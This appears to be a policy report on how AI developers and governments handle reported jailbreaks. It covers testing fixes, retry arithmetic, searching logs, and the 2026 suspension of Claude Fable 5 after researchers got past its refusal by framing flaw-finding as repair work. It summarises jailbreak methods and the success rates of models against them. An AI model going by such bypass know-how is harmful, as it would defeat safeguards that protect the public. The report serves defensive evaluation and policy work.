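The developer can stop new training jobs within hours and switch off suspicious copies of the model, since both run on its own servers. Stopping all training would also cut off legitimate customers who may have built products on the service, so it is better to pause only the affected type of training if the team can identify it. The team can then search past uploads for examples like those used in the technique and test the copies trained on them.

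For a lasting fix, the developer can screen uploaded training data and test every modified model on a fixed set of harmful requests before the customer can use it. Screening can miss training examples that look harmless individually, but the test measures their effect on the model. False alarms are also more manageable than when checking requests, because there are fewer training jobs to check. If customers submit 1,000 training jobs a day and the checks wrongly flag 1 percent, staff have ten harmless jobs to review.

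Classifiers that read text remain useful after a model is modified because they run outside it. Probes may be less reliable because fine-tuning may change the model's activation patterns enough to make a probe miss what it was trained to detect. OpenAI already trains its probes separately for each model because these patterns differ between models. A developer that relies on probes should therefore also check them on each modified copy.

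### Abilities that may be too basic to block

Anthropic says some jailbreaks may exploit fundamental abilities that a model needs for ordinary work, such as reading code or following unusual instructions. Trying to train away such an ability would make the model worse for everyone.

This is a stronger argument against retraining the model than against using classifiers, because a classifier can leave the ability intact and block only dangerous uses. Cunningham and colleagues found that an attack which gets past a check of the prompt often becomes recognisable once the model starts to answer. Even a partial block may force attackers to disguise their requests more heavily and so raise the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken. But developers can't count on that. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 percent of hacking tasks under the best automated jailbreak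 and 83.6 percent without it.

The argument is more convincing when the dangerous output is also ordinary work. Finding a flaw in a program is the same task whether the person asking will repair it or exploit it, and a classifier can't tell which from the text. Anthropic therefore tries to block only the automatic writing of exploits and the discovery of flaws that other widely available models couldn't find.

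For tasks like these, the developer has to control who uses the ability, so the block also depends on the security of vetted accounts. An attacker who takes over a security researcher's account gets the less restricted model without a jailbreak. OpenAI requires individual members of its cybersecurity programme to turn on extra account protection, and returns those who don't to the ordinary safeguards.

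## Checking that the block holds

A new block will usually stop the reported prompt, because the engineers built it with that prompt in front of them. But an attacker who runs into the block will change the wording or add another trick, and the underlying weakness may still be there. Grok 4.5 would have looked nearly safe to anyone who tried only Barton-Cooper's 2025 jailbreak, which got one harmful answer in 358 attempts. Yet 63 of FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks for the same model.

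### Five tests, in order

The team can start with the cheapest test and return to the engineers as soon as one fails.

1. The original prompt. Testers send it unchanged, many times, to the live product. They use ordinary accounts, since staff accounts may have different safeguards.
2. Reworded variants. The engineers must have kept these out of the classifier's training data, or a good result may only mean that the classifier has memorised them.
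3. Combinations with known methods. Published techniques can beat a model when someone combines them, as Barton-Cooper's jailbreak did.
4. Other languages, formats, settings and products.
5. A fresh attempt to break the model by people who know how the fix works.

The fourth test covers many products, models, settings and areas of harm. A block in the chat app may be missing from the programming interface, a coding tool or a cloud provider's copy of the model. Older models that are still on sale need testing too, as does the weaker model that receives suspect requests. Settings can matter as much as wording. When Barton-Cooper let models reason at length before answering, his jailbreak's success rate fell from 56 to 22 percent on Gemini 3 Pro but rose from 17 to 30 percent on Grok 4 Fast. Results also vary by area of harm. Davies reports that AISI's testers took five hours to break safeguards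 against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, so a good result in biology doesn't show that the block holds elsewhere.

For the fresh attempt, the testers need more information than an attacker would have. When AISI tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI let AISI's staff read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' labels as they appeared. For biosecurity tests, OpenAI also gave AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off selected protections so that the testers could probe the others separately. Probing them separately can reveal that only one layer is stopping an attack, so the next attacker would have to beat only that one. Testers with this much access will find weaknesses faster than an outsider would, so their times overstate how easy an attack is. But an outsider may have months to keep trying,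 while testers usually have days.

The team can add automated search to the human testing. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Why old attacks flatter a new defence

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar sequence of tests. OpenAI first replayed known cyber jailbreaks against Astra and its safeguards, and none produced a qualifying result on ExploitBench, the test of attack-building described earlier. Systematic variations on known attacks produced no successful exploits either. OpenAI then searched for new techniques and found jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. It would have missed these if it had stopped after the variations. It has put mitigations in place and is still testing them.

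Old attacks also make a new defence look better than it is because they were chosen for working against earlier defences. OpenAI built one of its test sets from prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3 percent of the prompts in the most severe biology category, and Astra refused 98.2 percent. Astra is probably much more robust, but some of the gap exists because the prompts were aimed at its predecessors. OpenAI partly dealt with this by taking half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate Astra's training data. A team checking a fix has the same problem, since the finder wrote the reported prompt against the old safeguards and only the fresh attempt produces attacks designed for the new ones.

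Each round of tests should also include harmless requests, because a classifier that blocks everything would pass all five tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent for Sol.

### What zero successes can prove

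Even if no attempt succeeds, the true success rate may be above zero. If the attempts are independent and the rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ n. A team that sees no success in 300 attempts can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts, which is practical for an automated test but not for a human tester.

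The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Testing three thousand rewordings of one prompt provides very little evidence about whether the block would stop a prompt built on a different idea.

### The arithmetic of retries

As shown earlier, an attacker with a 1 percent chance per attempt has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Closing accounts changes the calculation. If the developer closes an account after m attempts, then

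chance of success per account = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

and the attacker needs, on average, 1 divided by that chance in accounts. With five attempts per account, the chance is 4.9 percent and the average is about 20 accounts.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts before the account closes | Chance of success per account | Accounts needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 4.9% | 20 |
| 1% | 20 | 18.2% | 5.5 |
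| 0.1% | 5 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2.0% | 50 |

The number of accounts an attacker needs varies widely around the average. When the average is 20, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 14 accounts and a 5 percent chance of still having failed after 60. How much protection this gives depends mainly on how hard it is to open an account. Twenty accounts are a nuisance for a hobbyist and a small expense for a criminal group, but they are a serious obstacle if each one needs a verified identity.

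The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before.
- The developer notices every failed attempt and counts it.
- The developer cannot link a new account to the closed ones.
- One success is all the attacker needs.

The first assumption is the weakest. Attackers learn from refusals, so their later attempts are better than their early ones. A success rate of 1 percent can also mean that one prompt in a hundred works every time. Whoever finds that prompt can share it, and anyone who has it needs only one account. The team should therefore rerun each successful attempt many times to see whether it works reliably.

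The last assumption often favours the attacker too much. A serious cyberattack takes many exchanges with the model, and OpenAI argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the model's performance degrades and the attacker's costs rise exponentially. In the 1 percent example, getting 20 separate answers would take about 2,000 attempts and 400 accounts. A universal jailbreak that keeps working for a whole session removes this protection, so a fix has to be tested on long tasks as well as single questions.

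Closing accounts after five flags would also hurt innocent users. The classifier in the earlier example wrongly blocks one in ten harmless security requests, so a security engineer would collect five flags in about 50 requests. The developer can limit this damage by counting only attempts that closely match the reported technique.

### AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's testers needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to OpenAI. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions with the model working as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration fault, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

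OpenAI also reported that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other testing campaigns with outside experts. That evidence is useful, but it doesn't fill the gap that the fault left. Testers can catch such a fault early by first sending a prompt that the new safeguards are certain to block. If the model answers, they have the wrong version.

AISI and OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, with AISI reporting jailbreaks, OpenAI improving the system, and AISI trying again. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and they did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

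By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks that AISI reported. OpenAI says it generally reproduces, mitigates and retests each reported jailbreak, but it published no retest results for AISI's. It also made a weaker claim about AISI's jailbreaks than about the findings of the four private testing organisations, which it said it had mitigated in full. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, which suggests that the fixes addressed individual attacks better than the underlying weakness.

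Each fix may still have made the next jailbreak harder to find for outsiders, who, unlike the testers, could not see inside the safeguards. To tell whether it did, readers would need to know how long AISI spent on each round, but OpenAI says only "within hours". The six hours for GPT-5.5 are not a useful comparison because the testers' access may have differed.

The four private organisations found no jailbreak for Astra that both unlocked forbidden help and left the model able to provide it. OpenAI's system card reports no AISI test of Astra's misuse safeguards. By late November 2026, AISI had published posts on GPT-5.5's hacking abilities and on Astra's behaviour in simulated attacks, but none on the misuse safeguards of GPT-5.6 or any later OpenAI model. Outsiders therefore depend on the developer's account of whether its fixes worked. A government test before and after a fix, like the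 US test of Fable 5's new classifier, is better evidence, especially if the testers publish the results themselves.

### One jailbreak, retested on hosted models

Barton-Cooper's retests are a rare example of an outsider testing one known jailbreak across the industry. He put 179 harmful requests to 23 models from seven developers, each once on its own and once inside his jailbreak. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and he counted only scores of 1 as successes. Sixteen of the models were hosted, none of them OpenAI's. The other seven had public weights, and most did badly.

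The table shows success rates for most of the hosted models, first with reasoning off or at its minimum and then with it set high.

| Developer | Model | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 21.8% |
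| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.6% | 0% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 Fast | 17.3% | 30.2% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted completely. Meta's probably did too, since the one apparent success against them was probably a scoring error. Grok 4.5 gave a single partial answer. Google's models improved with each generation, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was still very vulnerable in one area, cyber requests, where it answered 26 of 29 with little reasoning and 19 with a lot. The tests don't cover Gemini 4.

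A low success rate doesn't prove that the developer fixed this jailbreak on purpose. Better general safety training or a new classifier could have the same effect, and Barton-Cooper thinks a combination of the two explains Anthropic's results. The best evidence of a deliberate change concerns Grok 4. It was among the easiest models to jailbreak when he first tried in autumn 2025, but in later tests the prompt worked only 11.2 percent of the time, so SpaceXAI had presumably changed something while the model was in use. By then, the visible parts of the Grok models' reasoning often mentioned a flag for biological risk just before a refusal, which looks more like a general safeguard for biology than a response to his report. The company has not confirmed either explanation.

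It also matters which layer blocks a request. Judging by how often the models returned nothing, Grok's outer filters stopped 30 to 41 percent of the plain requests and none of the jailbroken ones, which the models then had to refuse on their own. By contrast, with reasoning on, Muse Spark 1.1 blocked all 179 jailbroken requests before answering.

Barton-Cooper tested a single version of the prompt, usually once per request and setting. Zero successes in 179 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.7 percent, and he did not systematically test the variants an attacker would try next. The high figures are therefore more informative than the low ones. A model clearly has a problem if it still answers a year-old prompt, but refusing that prompt passes only the first of the five tests.

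### Searching past records

The developer also has to search its records for earlier use of the technique, because a block only stops future use. It should suspend routine deletion of those records as soon as a credible report arrives, or the oldest ones may be lost while it designs the search.

Staff can search stored conversations for exact copies of the prompt, then for text that closely resembles it, and finally run the retrained classifier over them. Probes are harder to use because the developer is unlikely to have stored the activations and would have to run each old conversation through the model again. Before searching, staff should set aside the accounts of the finder and the official testers, whose attempts will otherwise dominate the results.

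A service with 100 million requests a day produces 3 billion in 30 days. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them would produce 3 million false alarms. If a second automated check cleared 99 percent of those, staff would still need 1,000 hours to read the remaining 30,000 at two minutes each. Narrowing the search to the affected model and the area of harm makes the review manageable.

For each real match, investigators need to know whether the model answered, how dangerous the answer was and what else the account did. Failed attempts in the days before a success suggest the user developed the technique independently. A first attempt that works perfectly suggests the user got the technique from someone else and it is already circulating. In that case, the team can look for other accounts with the same wording and warn the other developers.

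### What the search costs in privacy

A useful search requires the full text of requests and answers, along with the time, the model version, the account and an identifier that links the messages in a conversation. The records also have to go back far enough. Barton-Cooper first got his jailbreak working on 9 September 2025 and wrote to SpaceXAI in October. A developer that kept records for 30 days and received such a report on 20 October would have no records from before 20 September.

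Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their data. OpenAI says it honours these agreements when monitoring Astra for unauthorised actions, so it cannot always explain in detail why it paused a conversation. Some requests through its programming interface also lack a lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor cannot join them into a full sequence or pause the conversation automatically. A search for past misuse would have the same gaps. The developer can ask customers whose data it doesn't keep to search their own records for signs of the technique, though they may not have kept any either.

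Keeping every conversation would solve this, but at serious risk to users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets, and a store of those conversations is a target for thieves, litigants and governments. Nearly all of the conversations come from people who have done nothing wrong.

A developer could sort conversations by topic, as OpenAI's monitoring already does, and keep all those about biology or cybersecurity for several months while deleting the rest sooner. This works better than keeping only flagged conversations for longer, which fails for the techniques that matter most. A jailbreak that evades the classifier leaves no flag, so its traces are deleted with the ordinary traffic. Sorting by topic might still miss a well-disguised request, and biologists and security researchers would lose more privacy than other users, but far fewer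 people would be affected than if the developer kept every conversation that long. OpenAI makes a similar trade-off with individual accounts by giving its monitoring more context for users it considers high-risk.

The developer can also limit who reads the records it keeps. Software can search them so that staff see only the matches, and the developer can log every time someone opens a conversation. It should delete the extra records when the case closes.

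### When to close the case

How much evidence the team needs depends on the severity of the finding. For a minor jailbreak, blocking the original and its variants is enough. For a severe one, the team should be able to answer yes to all of these questions:

- Does the success rate stay below a limit that the team set before testing, on every product and model that offers the ability?
- Have testers who know the fix spent a set number of hours without finding a new version of the same technique?
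- Has someone outside the team that built the fix repeated the main tests?
- Has the team searched the available records and dealt with every account that used the technique?
- Do the tests still pass after the team has removed its temporary measures?

If the first-day response included a wide safety margin or a limit on long sessions, those measures may have stopped some of the attacks in the tests. Results obtained with them in place don't apply once they are removed.

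Setting the maximum acceptable success rate in advance matters because a team under pressure to restore normal service will be tempted to accept whatever rate it has reached. The developer can calculate this limit from the number of attempts it wants an attacker to need. If it wants an attacker to need at least 200 accounts on average, and closes each account after five attempts, that is 1,000 attempts per success, so the success rate can be no more than about 0.1 percent.

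After closing a case, the developer should add the prompt and its variants to a protected test set and rerun them whenever it releases a model, changes a classifier or adds a product. It should reopen the case if any of them starts working again, if the technique appears in public, or if a new report seems to describe the same weakness. If, after several rounds of fixes and testing, a team can still find new working versions within hours, it cannot block the technique reliably and should consider limiting who can use the model.

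## Restricting or withdrawing the model

When a block isn't ready or keeps failing its tests, the developer can limit what the model does or who may use it. On a hosted model, these measures work within hours and are easy to reverse, but they also affect legitimate users. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic took offline worldwide in June 2026 after a US government order.

### Four ways to limit a model

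| Measure | Evidence that would justify it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one ability | The technique adds a lot, but only through one tool or kind of task | Everyone who uses that ability for honest work loses it |
| Limit access to vetted users | The technique unlocks an ability that defenders need too, or works too broadly to block one ability at a time | Students, independent researchers and small firms lose access |
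| Go back to an older model | Tests show that the older model resists the technique or cannot do the dangerous task | Users get worse answers, and products built on the newer model may fail |
| Withdraw the model | A severe technique is spreading or in use, and nothing narrower would stop it in time | Every user loses the model, including people defending computer systems |

A developer could disable one ability, for example by switching off the tool that lets a model run code, or by sending every request on a subject to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with nearly all of biology when it launched Fable 5. This works only against a narrow technique, because an attacker who can get the same result another way loses very little.

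Vetted access lets defenders keep working. Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards.

Restricting a model to approved organisations works only as well as the vetting of those organisations. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The company named in news reports denied this. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* adds that outsiders had gained access to the restricted model in April using information from a data breach.

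Going back to an older model can backfire, because a less capable model may be easier to jailbreak, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in Barton-Cooper's retests. The developer should try the technique on the older model before moving everyone to it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises clients to find every product that calls the suspended model, and to check their contracts and testing rules before switching to another.

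Withdrawing the model stops the technique completely on that model, but it disrupts users more than any other response. One way to judge whether a day offline is worthwhile is to compare p × h with c, where p is the chance that the finding is as serious as people fear, h is the harm the day would prevent if it is, and c is the loss to users. If p is 5 percent, the day is worthwhile when h is more than 20 times c. But if attackers can get the same help from another model, h is close to zero, however alarming the finding looks. Testers will also revise p as they learn more, so a withdrawal that was justified on the first day may no longer be justified by the fourth.

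### What Amazon's researchers found

A finding by Amazon's researchers led to the Fable 5 order. They gave Fable 5 and two other Anthropic models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Katie Moussouris, who read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request, gives this account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

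A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same approach to find weaknesses in other people's software. The dispute was over how much this added to what attackers could already do. As described earlier, Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same.

### From launch to shutdown and back

The times below are US Eastern and come mainly from Herrera and Nolan, from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

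| When | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions the finding on a White House call about something else, then speaks to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | Amazon and at least five other companies call senior officials |
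| Friday 12 June, early | By an official's account, the administration spends hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| Friday, 1 pm | By the account of a source at Anthropic, officials give the company 90 minutes to take both models down |
| Friday, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's export-control letter |
| Friday, about 10 pm | Both models are offline for all users |
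| Sunday 14 June | Senior Anthropic technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| Tuesday 16 June | The talks have ended without agreement |
| Friday 26 June | The Commerce Department lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| Tuesday 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone from both models. Its other models stayed available.

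Amazon had told Anthropic about the finding before Jassy raised it with the White House. Accounts differ on why Amazon was testing the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Having invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, Amazon was in an awkward position to give the warning, but the investment also made the warning more credible because Amazon stood to lose money if the model failed. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

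The partial return on 26 June covered US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the exemption extended to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but did not mention Fable 5.

By the end of June, Anthropic had the new classifier described earlier, which blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but produces more false positives in coding and debugging. According to Anthropic's announcement, which is the public source for the verdict, the US testing centre CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, since it belongs to the department that had imposed the controls. If the earlier safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier does little to justify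 18 days of controls.

The controls ended on conditions. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or appeal. Anthropic and its partners also began drafting the severity scale described earlier, so that the next dispute might start from a shared measure.

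### Why officials acted

Anthropic had said for months that models of this class were too dangerous to give to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept ordinary users from accessing its dangerous abilities. Two days after the launch, a company that both sides trusted reported a way to bypass them. Officials could not know that night how much further the technique might go.

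David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pausing access. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an official who called the controls "a last resort". The entertainment site We Got This Covered reports that an official said the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings. That would confirm that the technique worked, but not that it gave attackers anything new.

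There may have been other reasons for the order. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak, and Nolan notes that the evidence for the suspicion was unclear. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had widened access to Mythos.

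These concerns would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A way round Fable 5's safeguards gives nothing new to users of Mythos 5, which already has fewer safeguards. If officials were worried about who had access, they could have asked Anthropic to remove particular organisations. A source close to Anthropic said that a few weeks earlier it had quickly cut off one telecommunications company at the government's request.

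Politics makes the government's motives harder to judge. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, which came after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. But Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

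### Why Anthropic and security experts objected

Anthropic argued that the finding was narrow and the process unfair. It said that the technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws, that the government had given only verbal evidence, and that the letter did not explain the national security concern. It also warned that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, all new releases would essentially stop, since every company's safeguards have such weaknesses.

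The company's statement supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a legal process, provided that the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of models two days before the letter arrived.

Moussouris objected on behalf of defenders. She helped write the international standards for handling security flaws and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. The researchers had asked the model to repair code and test the repairs, which defenders do every day. In her view, this did not bypass a safeguard. She compared the order with the 2013 export controls on "intrusion software", which were worded so broadly that they also covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives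 signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Moussouris also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model less useful for defence. Anthropic was able to block the technique with a new classifier, but the classifier also causes more false positives in debugging, which is the harm she predicted.

The evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic and Moussouris. Its main weakness is that Anthropic ran the comparison itself, on flaws that other people had already found. The blogger thezvi proposed a better test in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Testers would attack real code containing an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not. They would not know where the flaw was, and some would use Fable 5 with the reported technique while others used the weaker models. If the technique gave a real advantage, Fable 5 would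 do better. A test like this could have answered the officials' question within days.

Anthropic's weakest point is how it handled Friday. The published accounts describe a demand to fix or withdraw the model and an argument about how serious the finding was, but no offer of a smaller, temporary measure. The company could have proposed sending security-related coding requests to Opus 4.8 over the weekend while both sides ran tests. Programmers would have gotten worse answers for a few days, and officials might have refused, but the offer would have countered the charge that the company wasn't taking them seriously.

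### Acting before the facts are settled

Some people argue that a government must be able to step in before experts agree, because technical disputes can last for weeks and a serious attack may take only hours. A developer can switch a hosted model back on, but nobody can undo an attack on a power grid. Developers also lose money while a model is offline, so they should not be the only judges of whether to keep it running. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran make a related case for a bill that would give the government emergency power to order a shutdown, and a supporter quoted by Lieu's office praised them for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

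This is a good argument for a short pause. If officials on Thursday night thought there was a 20 percent chance that the finding was severe, a day offline was justified as long as, in the severe case, it would prevent more than five times the harm it caused. That isn't an unreasonable judgement about a model its own maker had described as exceptionally dangerous. But officials who reason this way also have to update their estimate as evidence comes in. Anthropic was already reporting on Friday that other public models could find the same flaws, and officials could have checked that over the weekend.

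The suspension did more harm the longer it lasted. Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, reports that a firm called Legion said each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. Politicians in France and Britain concluded that they should depend less on American AI. Nolan also quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government in future. That may be the most lasting harm to containment, because a company has a reason not to report a jailbreak if it expects the report to lead to its model being shut down.

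An emergency power could avoid much of this if each order expired after a few days unless officials showed that the technique gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Officials would have to share their evidence confidentially with the developer and consider narrower measures first. An independent team would test the finding, and a court could review any extension. The government could still act immediately under these limits.

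### GPT-5.6 and the question of equal treatment

On 26 June, the day some partners regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it offered the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and did not want this process to become the norm. The government cleared a wider release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the models the next day.

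AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before that launch and expected to find more. *Policy Pulse* calls this finding arguably worse than Amazon's, because the jailbreaks worked across many tasks and helped the model carry out long attacks on its own.

There are reasons to treat the two models differently:

- OpenAI limited access before the public had the model, so nobody lost a service they relied on.
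- OpenAI did what the government asked, while Anthropic refused to withdraw its model.
- OpenAI had worked on the reported jailbreaks before the launch, whereas the Amazon technique still worked on Fable 5 when the order came.
- Officials considered Mythos more dangerous. One told Axios that no other model on the market had passed the level it set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government first.

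OpenAI could also argue that GPT-5.6 helps defenders more than attackers. OpenAI says its tests suggest that the model is better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.

Even so, the government treated the two cases differently. The preview lasted 13 days, and trusted partners could keep working during it. The order against Anthropic cut off everyone, including defenders, and Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 and a half days. The differences in timing and cooperation justify a gentler process for OpenAI, but not a higher tolerance for jailbreaks. If GPT-5.6, which had several known universal jailbreaks and probably more to come, was safe enough to release after fixes, then one narrow technique that added little was a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide. The government may also have cleared GPT-5.6 too easily. Nobody outside the government can tell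 which mistake it made, because it published no standard for either decision.

The GPT-5.6 preview is still the better example for future cases. A developer can release a model to a small group first, fix the problems testers find, and widen access as the safeguards improve. A government that wants time to test a model does less damage by asking for that time before launch than by ordering a shutdown afterwards.

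### What US law allows

The US has no law written for withdrawing an AI model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary reviews before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department instead used export controls, by sending an "is informed" letter. The department uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and they take effect immediately, without public consultation.

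Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That rule is an odd basis for the order, which covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries.

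The main legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, and the model's weights never leave the developer's servers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The government's best reply, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that a foreign company can copy many of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the US don't cover a program's finished code, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the original.

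Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He notes that the rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, a definition that could cover a model's answers about computer attacks. This would be a reason to control dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require showing that the safeguards don't work. He wrote before the letter became public, and the Harvard essay points out that the letter targets the models rather than particular answers.

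CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access. A companion bill is awaiting a vote in the Senate, according to the law firm Freshfields. The effort suggests that many members of Congress think the department lacks this power. Legion, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave a court little to decide.

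On 27 August, a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her ruling that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish the company. The case concerned a power other than export control, so the ruling doesn't forbid another export-control letter, but it suggests officials should expect a court to ask for evidence.

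The other is Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July. Rep. Ted Lieu was still pressing for its passage in August, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Under the bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, large developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so when a model in use causes catastrophic harm, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. As Tom's Hardware describes it, the bill would not cover a jailbreak like Amazon's, which had caused no harm.

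For now, export controls are the government's quickest tool, but their legal basis is still uncertain. A company that receives such a letter will probably comply before disputing it, as Anthropic did, because disobeying can bring criminal penalties.

### What EU and UK law allow

The European Commission has a clearer power under the EU's AI Act, which lets it ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can test the model and open a formal dialogue with the company before asking for any of these measures. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine a company that refuses. The fine can be up to 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review it.

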